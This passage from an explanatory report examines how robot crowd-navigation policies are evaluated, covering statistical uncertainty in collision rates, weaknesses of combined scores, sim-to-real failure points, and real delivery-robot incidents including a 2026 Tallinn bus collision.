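| 1,250 | 0.24% | ±1.7 points |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | ±0.8 points |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | ±0.3 points |

SARL had no collisions in 500 trips, but a robot that collides once in every 170 trips could also produce that record. Showing that a robot collides less than once in 10,000 trips would take about 30,000 trips without a collision, and the result would still hold only for the simulated crowd in the test.

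Tests on real robots have far fewer trials. Liu and colleagues ran 18 indoor trials, with 15 successes and no collisions with people. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 59 to 96 percent, and the true rate of collisions with people could be as high as 15 percent.

Many published differences are smaller than their uncertainty. Liu and colleagues reported success rates of 87 percent with constant-velocity forecasts, 89 percent with a learned predictor and 90 percent with people's true future positions, each from 500 trips. If the trips were independent, the 2-point difference between the first two would have an uncertainty of 4 points either way. The last two differ by five trips. The order is plausible, since better forecasts should help, but these results do not establish it.

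Li and Garcke's lead of 3.6 points on the open floor is also within the uncertainty of 3.9 points. Their lead of 10.2 points on the walled floor is much more secure, at about seven times its standard error. Across three training runs, the success rates had standard deviations of 1.4 points for the five-step policy and 2.1 for CrowdNav++.

Researchers could learn more from the same number of trips by running both policies on identical scenes and publishing the result for each scene. Suppose one policy succeeds in ten more scenes than the other out of 500. The success rates would be the same whether the policies had different outcomes in 12 scenes or in 40. With 12, the better policy must have succeeded in 11 of them, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. With 40, the split would be 25 to 15, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance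 about 15 percent of the time.

Running more test trips does not reduce the variation between training runs. Zhou and colleagues tested their policies on ten sets of 500 scenes. In scenes with 20 people, their reward for smooth paths lowered the collision rate from 12.9 to 9.8 percent. With 5,000 trips, the margin of error from testing is only about 1.2 points on that difference. But they do not report repeated training runs, so a lucky run could account for some of the improvement.

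This variation can be very large, as it was for CrowdNav++ among groups of people in the tests by Yao and colleagues. With only three training runs, a 95 percent confidence interval around its average success rate extends about 38 percentage points either way, so a buyer can infer almost nothing about the next robot trained by the same method. The same calculation for Yao and colleagues' full system in its original crowd gives a collision rate of 2.9 percent, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

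### Comparing scores from different papers

Even a precise score describes only one test. Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 87.0 percent for a version of the CrowdNav++ network among 20 people, the same figure that Liu and colleagues gave. The match is a coincidence, because Zhou and colleagues ran a different test. They started people on a circle with a radius of 6 metres, used CrowdNav's sparse reward and stopped each trip after 30 seconds.

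Scores depend heavily on the number of people. When Zhou and colleagues trained and tested the same network among five people, it collided on 6.6 percent of trips, about half its rate among 20. Scores also depend on how the pedestrians behave. In one *HiCrowd* test, pedestrians use ORCA to avoid the robot, whereas in CrowdNav++ they ignore it.

Arrival rates also aren't comparable when a collision ends the trip in one test, as in CrowdNav++, but not in another, as in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*. Some robots also receive information that others lack, such as everyone's exact velocity. Liu and colleagues' best-informed policy receives everyone's future path.

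The same baseline may behave differently in different papers. Liu et al. and Yao et al. both tested ORCA on nearly the same benchmark and found similar success rates, 69.0 and 67.8 percent. But Liu et al.'s robot averaged 14.8 seconds per trip with an intrusion time ratio of 19.6 percent, while Yao et al.'s averaged 22.8 seconds with a ratio of 1.1 percent. These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the two groups probably used different settings, such as the extra clearance around people, or calculated the measures differently.

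Testing the same policies in two different crowds helps show how far their scores depend on the crowd. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation*, did this with two programs that generate pedestrians from recordings of real places. The new program, ACG, learns how a person's age or phone use affects their walking, unlike the older one, CrowdES. ACG learned from video of six scenes, including a primary school and university campuses, in which the researchers had labelled children, the adults with them, phone users and people on vehicles such as bicycles.

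Lee and colleagues trained four policies among CrowdES pedestrians and tested them in unfamiliar scenes with both kinds of crowd. RGL is a graph-network policy from 2020, and LSTM-RL uses a recurrent network.

| Policy | CrowdES: success | CrowdES: collisions | ACG: success | ACG: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 96.4% | 2.2% | 85.2% | 12.0% |
| RGL | 93.8% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 12.7% |
| LSTM-RL | 96.7% | 2.4% | 86.5% | 11.3% |
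| CrowdNav++ | 61.1% | 9.0% | 49.1% | 24.5% |

Changing the crowd more than doubled every policy's collision rate and raised SARL's more than fivefold. One likely reason is the speed of people on vehicles, who averaged 2.23 metres per second in the recordings and 2.06 in ACG, but only 0.39 in CrowdES. A robot trained in CrowdES therefore had little practice with fast riders.

CrowdNav++ came last in both crowds, behind three older methods. Collisions account for less than a quarter of its failures among CrowdES pedestrians, so it probably ran out of time on most of the rest. A policy that does well on a small square floor may need different settings or a longer time limit in a scene modelled on a real street. The low rank here shows that a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another, but it does not prove that the older methods are better in general.

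Training on ACG crowds lowered the collision rates of all four policies in both kinds of crowd. SARL's rate among ACG pedestrians fell from 12.0 to 7.4 percent, which is still a collision on about one trip in 14. In the original CrowdNav test, SARL had no collisions.

### Combining everything into one score

A robot may be safer than another but slower, which makes it hard to say which is better. Zhou and colleagues proposed settling this with a weighted total of five scores, each between 0 and 1:

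total = 0.40 × safety + 0.25 × success + 0.15 × comfort + 0.12 × smoothness + 0.08 × speed

Safety has the largest weight, and its score depends on the collision rate:

safety = 1 / (1 + (collision rate / threshold)⁴)

At the threshold, the safety score is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 5 percent for their crowd of five people and 10 percent for their crowd of 20.

Robots with very different collision rates can get nearly the same total score. In tests with five pedestrians, a robot using ORCA hit someone on 4.3 percent of trips and reached its goal on all the others. A robot using the social force model hit someone on only 1.4 percent of trips but ran out of time on 38.8 percent. Their published totals are 0.790 and 0.791, respectively, although ORCA's five component scores add up to 0.779, which is still close. An operator choosing a robot for a hospital would want to see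 the collision rates as well as the total, because the ORCA robot hit people about three times as often.

The formula also barely penalizes rare collisions. Zhou and colleagues wanted the safety score to respond strongly to small changes when the collision rate is low, but raising a small fraction to the fourth power has the opposite effect. With the 5 percent threshold, going from no collisions to one in every 100 trips lowers the safety score from 1 to 0.998. The score is most sensitive at a collision rate of about 4.4 percent.

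Higher speed can then offset collisions in the overall score. A straight run to the goal takes 8 seconds in these tests, and the speed score is 8 divided by the average trip time in seconds. A robot that cut its average from 14 to 10.5 seconds would raise its overall score by about 0.015. If it also went from hitting nobody to hitting someone on 2 percent of trips, it would lose about the same amount, including the effect of the lower success score, and end up with roughly the score it started with.

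The choice of threshold has an even larger effect. The best policy in the 20-person crowd hit someone on 9.8 percent of trips, yet it scored 0.516 for safety and 0.681 in total. With the stricter threshold used for the smaller crowd, it would have scored about 0.06 for safety and about 0.50 in total. Collisions may be harder to avoid in a denser crowd, but they are no less harmful to the people involved. Setting a maximum collision rate first, and comparing comfort and speed only among the robots that meet it, would prevent high comfort and speed scores from offsetting frequent collisions.

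### Recommendations for better tests

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) says that choosing weights for different measures remains an open problem. The right weights depend on the robot's job. A hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor can reasonably be less polite than one delivering the post.

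Francis and colleagues therefore recommend reporting many measures separately. They count collisions with people separately from collisions with walls, which would have made the walled CrowdNav++ results easier to interpret. They also include timeouts, time spent stalled, the smallest distance to a person, and the shortest time to a collision if everyone kept moving in a straight line. Researchers should state any threshold they use, because what counts as a good value depends on it.

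They also ask for histograms or other information about the spread of results, since an average can hide the worst trips. For example, two robots might both keep an average minimum distance of 0.4 metres from people, while one sometimes passes within a few centimetres.

Random crowds mix many kinds of encounter, so a single success rate cannot show which kind a robot handles badly. Francis and colleagues suggest testing common situations separately, such as overtaking someone, meeting at a blind corner or sharing a narrow doorway. A "scenario card" for each situation records the layout, what the robot and the people are trying to do, and what counts as success or failure. The card for a head-on meeting requires enough room for both to pass but does not prescribe how the person walks, so the encounter stays in the data even if the person stops to answer a phone. CrowdNav++ uses an open floor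 without corners or doorways, so it cannot test several of these situations.

The paper recommends that benchmarks include a simple baseline, such as a robot that drives straight at its goal and stops for obstacles. It suggests at least 30 trials on a real robot as a rule of thumb, or a number calculated from the variation in the data. Thirty trials may be enough to reveal a large difference in speed or comfort, but they are far too few for assessing collisions, because a robot that completes all 30 safely could still have a collision rate of 9.5 percent.

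Measures such as comfort and politeness depend on people's reactions, and many researchers at the symposium considered human ratings the best evidence for them. Others pointed out that such ratings are expensive and difficult to collect well. Francis and colleagues recommend screening policies in simulation, then asking people about the safer ones with a questionnaire tested for reliability and bias. Long questionnaires produce less reliable answers, and people who know robots well may judge them differently from people who do not. None of the nine benchmarks the paper compares had a fully validated questionnaire, although one group was working on it. Two years later, Kabir and Mysorewala still listed inconsistent evaluation and the lack of standard social measures among the field's main problems.

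Safety ratings also measure something different from collisions. Lee and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of videos, and in 91.8 percent of responses about navigation safety, participants preferred the robot trained on ACG crowds. In this case, the preferred robot also had a lower collision rate. But people cannot judge from a video how often a robot will hit someone over thousands of trips.

People's familiarity with a robot can distort its collision count. Some participants at the symposium described robots that had a good safety record around their developers but then collided with visitors. According to a later review, the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way.

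## From simulation to real pavements

The CrowdNav simulator gives the policy the exact position of every person within range. On a pavement, the robot has to estimate those positions with a sensor and several programs, and the policy acts on wrong estimates as if they were right. Yao and colleagues trained a policy in CrowdNav and put it on an outdoor robot without retraining it, only clipping and smoothing its commands.

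Their robot, a ROSMASTER X3, has Mecanum wheels, whose angled rollers let it move sideways without turning. The simulated disc can do the same, so the robot suited the policy unusually well. The trials don't show how the policy would perform on a robot that has to turn first, like the TurtleBot that hit walls in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### What can fail between the scan and the wheels

The robot's lidar scans one flat slice of its surroundings about six times a second. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 25 centimetres between scans. A kerb below the slice does not appear in the scan. Yao and colleagues note that lighting can also disturb the sensor.

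The scan rate can also cause a timing error. In training, one time step lasted a quarter of a second, but scans arrive every sixth of a second. If a program treated each scan as one time step, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second would seem to move at 1 metre per second, and the robot would react too late. Yao and colleagues do not explain how their system converts between the two rates.

The DR-SPAAM paper reports an average precision of 70.3 percent for the network, which detects people. This score reflects both missed people and false alarms. It suggests that errors are common, but it is not the percentage of people the network finds. A false alarm, for example, could make the robot swerve towards a real person to avoid someone who isn't there.

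The tracker uses a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones, so it can estimate where someone is when the detector misses them for a few scans. To remove false alarms, the tracker keeps only people detected in more than 90 percent of scans since they first appeared.

This rule could also make the tracker drop real people. Suppose someone is in view for five seconds and then walks behind another pedestrian for one second. The detector has found them in 30 of 36 scans, or 83 percent, so the tracker drops them. If the tracker applies the rule exactly as Yao and colleagues describe it, the person must stay in view for about four more seconds before the policy receives their position again. The tracker may also swap the labels of two people who cross paths, giving each an uncertainty zone based on the other's movements.

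The predictor needs several observed positions before it can forecast a person's path well. In one simulated example, its first errors were larger than the uncertainty zones allowed for, and the zones took several time steps to adjust. Forecasts are therefore least reliable just after someone comes into view, which is a serious weakness if that person steps out close to the robot.

The policy may do badly in situations outside its training. The researchers trained it with goals up to about 12 metres away, so for longer trips they kept moving the goal to stay 5 metres ahead of the robot. The policy also has no separate input for walls or posts. Yao and colleagues can represent a fixed obstacle as a group of people standing still, but they say handling obstacles of any shape would require more sensing and mapping.

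Even a correct command can take effect too late. For example, the smoothing program might average each new velocity with the previous command. If the policy then orders a stop while the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, the next commands are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres per second, and so on. At six commands a second, the robot travels another 17 centimetres, on top of any braking distance. Yao and colleagues do not publish their smoothing formula, so their delay may be shorter or longer.

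The programs ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot through a router. Each main program took less than a tenth of a second at its slowest, which is fast enough for six decisions a second if their combined delay is not much longer. A poor connection would add to the delay, and a robot that loses its connection needs its own rule for stopping.

### Demonstrations on a terrace

Yao and colleagues ran their trials on an open terrace of more than 15 by 20 metres. Two seconds into one trial, the robot detected a person about to cross its path. It slowed down a second later, turned to pass behind them, and was clear after 4.5 seconds. In another trial, it passed through two very dense groups of people and reached its goal. With the moving goal, it travelled more than 20 metres.

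These trials were demonstrations, and the researchers describe representative episodes without giving the number of trials or a collision rate. In simulation, the same system collided on 2.9 percent of trips. At that rate, a robot would complete ten trips without a collision about three times in four, so a few successful episodes cannot show whether the robot was more or less safe outdoors than in the simulator. Yao and colleagues plan to run larger trials once the robot can handle fixed obstacles, and to measure how often a person has to intervene.

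### A red light in Tallinn

Commercial delivery robots already travel among pedestrians and traffic. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, one of them entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) cites Tallinn Transport, the city company that runs the buses, for the figure of up to nine injured. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports "at least nine". According to Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, a camera on the bus recorded the collision, which pushed the robot across the road.

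The robot was a Bolt delivery robot developed and operated by Starship Technologies. Starship blamed the evening light, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives more detail in *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, said that the advertisement was behind the traffic light, that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, and that the company would fix the sensor. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

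The company and the bus operator disagree about what happened next. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that the robot left before the police arrived. Tallinn Transport pointed out that leaving an accident without meeting the legal obligations may be an offence. Andrei Novikov, a member of its board, said the police would have to establish why the robot had driven away.

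Aaviksoo denied that the robot had fled. According to IT之家, he said it stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted a support team, which moved it off the road. According to The Machine Record, he said data from the robot showed that it was already at a safe spot beside the road while it waited. The register links no document from a regulator or court, so the only explanation for the red light so far is the company's.

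Nothing in that explanation indicates that the robot used a policy like those trained in CrowdNav, and a robot with any kind of steering program could misread a signal. The accident is relevant here because the people hurt were passengers inside a bus, and the robot touched none of them. A simulator of discs has no traffic lights, buses or passengers. Including the bus as a large, fast disc would only add one collision to the results. If the driver had stopped just in time, the simulator would have counted no collision, although the passengers could still have fallen.

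The accident also shows that where a robot stops matters. A robot that cannot tell whether a light is red can usually wait safely on the pavement, but stopping halfway across a road puts it in front of traffic. It therefore needs to check both the signal and its own sensors before it leaves the kerb. It also needs to respond sensibly after a collision, for example by staying nearby and calling for help. Most crowd-navigation benchmarks end the trip at the collision, so their policies are not trained to do this.

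### Other problems on pavements

The Tallinn accident fits a wider complaint. In *The Biggest Issues With Delivery Robots Are Exactly What You'd Think*, a September article for the technology site Engadget, McClure (2026) argues that delivery robots too often fail to follow the rules of the road or pavement.

Delivery robots also hit fixed objects. In cities including Chicago and Valence, they have driven into bus shelters and broken the glass panels, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor and not an official finding. The summary attributes the crashes to the navigation systems and mentions no injuries. A policy trained on an open floor without walls gets no practice avoiding shelters, but the summary does not show that these robots used such a policy.

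In an earlier collision in Tallinn, in April 2020, a delivery robot struck the wheel of a turning bus. Daily Baltic reports that nobody was hurt.

Wilkins reports that in an Arizona lawsuit, a 73-year-old woman alleges that a Starship robot pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. Crowd simulators are meant to measure this kind of harm from direct contact with pedestrians. If the allegation is true, a benchmark that ends at the first collision would have recorded only the push.

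### Field evidence comparable with simulation

A handful of press reports cannot provide an accident rate, because they leave out uneventful trips and probably most minor bumps. According to IT之家, Starship's website lists more than ten million deliveries and describes its robots as 99 percent autonomous. The number of deliveries would help only alongside a full count of contacts. What the 99 percent means depends on what the company measures. If it measures distance, people control the robots for 10 metres in every kilometre, which could be the hardest 10 metres, such as road crossings.

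Field results would be easier to compare with simulation if operators published the distance travelled, encounters with people, contacts, near misses and human interventions. The table shows the closest simulated equivalents, for Yao and colleagues' full system among pedestrians who ignored the robot.

| Field measure | Nearest figure from simulation |
|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 24.3 metres per trip on average |
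| Encounters with people | Not published |
| Contacts | 2.9% of trips, or about one every 830 metres |
| Near misses | The robot was in someone's path on 2.7% of time steps |
| Human interventions | None, since nobody supervises the simulated robot |

The figure of 830 metres relies on the published path lengths, which are too long for the robot's stated top speed. At that speed, the figure would be at most about 600 metres. It also depends heavily on how people behave. When the simulated pedestrians yielded, the same system collided on only 0.08 percent of trips, or about once every 30 kilometres if the trips were equally long. An operator who reports only contacts per kilometre therefore leaves out much of what determines that rate, including how pedestrians behaved.

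Counting encounters would help correct for this. Suppose two robots each travel 100 kilometres and touch one person. One works at night and passes 200 people, while the other works at lunchtime and passes 20,000. The first robot's contact rate per encounter is 100 times the second's. Researchers would have to define an encounter, for example as a person coming within two metres, and use the same definition in the simulator. They would also need a separate camera or a human observer, because a robot's own log leaves out everyone its detector misses.

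Contact also means different things in simulation and on real pavements. A simulator counts overlaps between discs that are wider than most people's bodies. Field researchers could record physical touches and calculate disc overlaps from people's measured positions. Recording the speed at contact would help separate a light brush from a dangerous impact. Injuries without contact need a separate count, or the results could leave out cases like a passenger's fall on a braking bus.

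It takes thousands of trips to establish a low collision rate, so near misses provide useful information sooner than collisions do. The intrusion time ratio is suitable for real robots because researchers can calculate it afterwards from recorded movements. At the simulated rates, ten minutes of driving would include about 65 time steps with an intrusion but only about one collision. Many of those steps would belong to the same encounter, so they are not independent evidence. On streets, a count of near misses should also include drivers or cyclists who brake or swerve because of the robot.

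Human interventions make the contact count harder to interpret, because a supervisor who stops the robot may have prevented a collision. If a robot makes 1,000 trips, with contacts on 2 of them and interventions on 30 others, it could have hit someone on anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2 percent of trips without a supervisor. Researchers could narrow this range by replaying each intervention in a simulator and letting the policy continue, but the result would depend on how the simulated pedestrians react.
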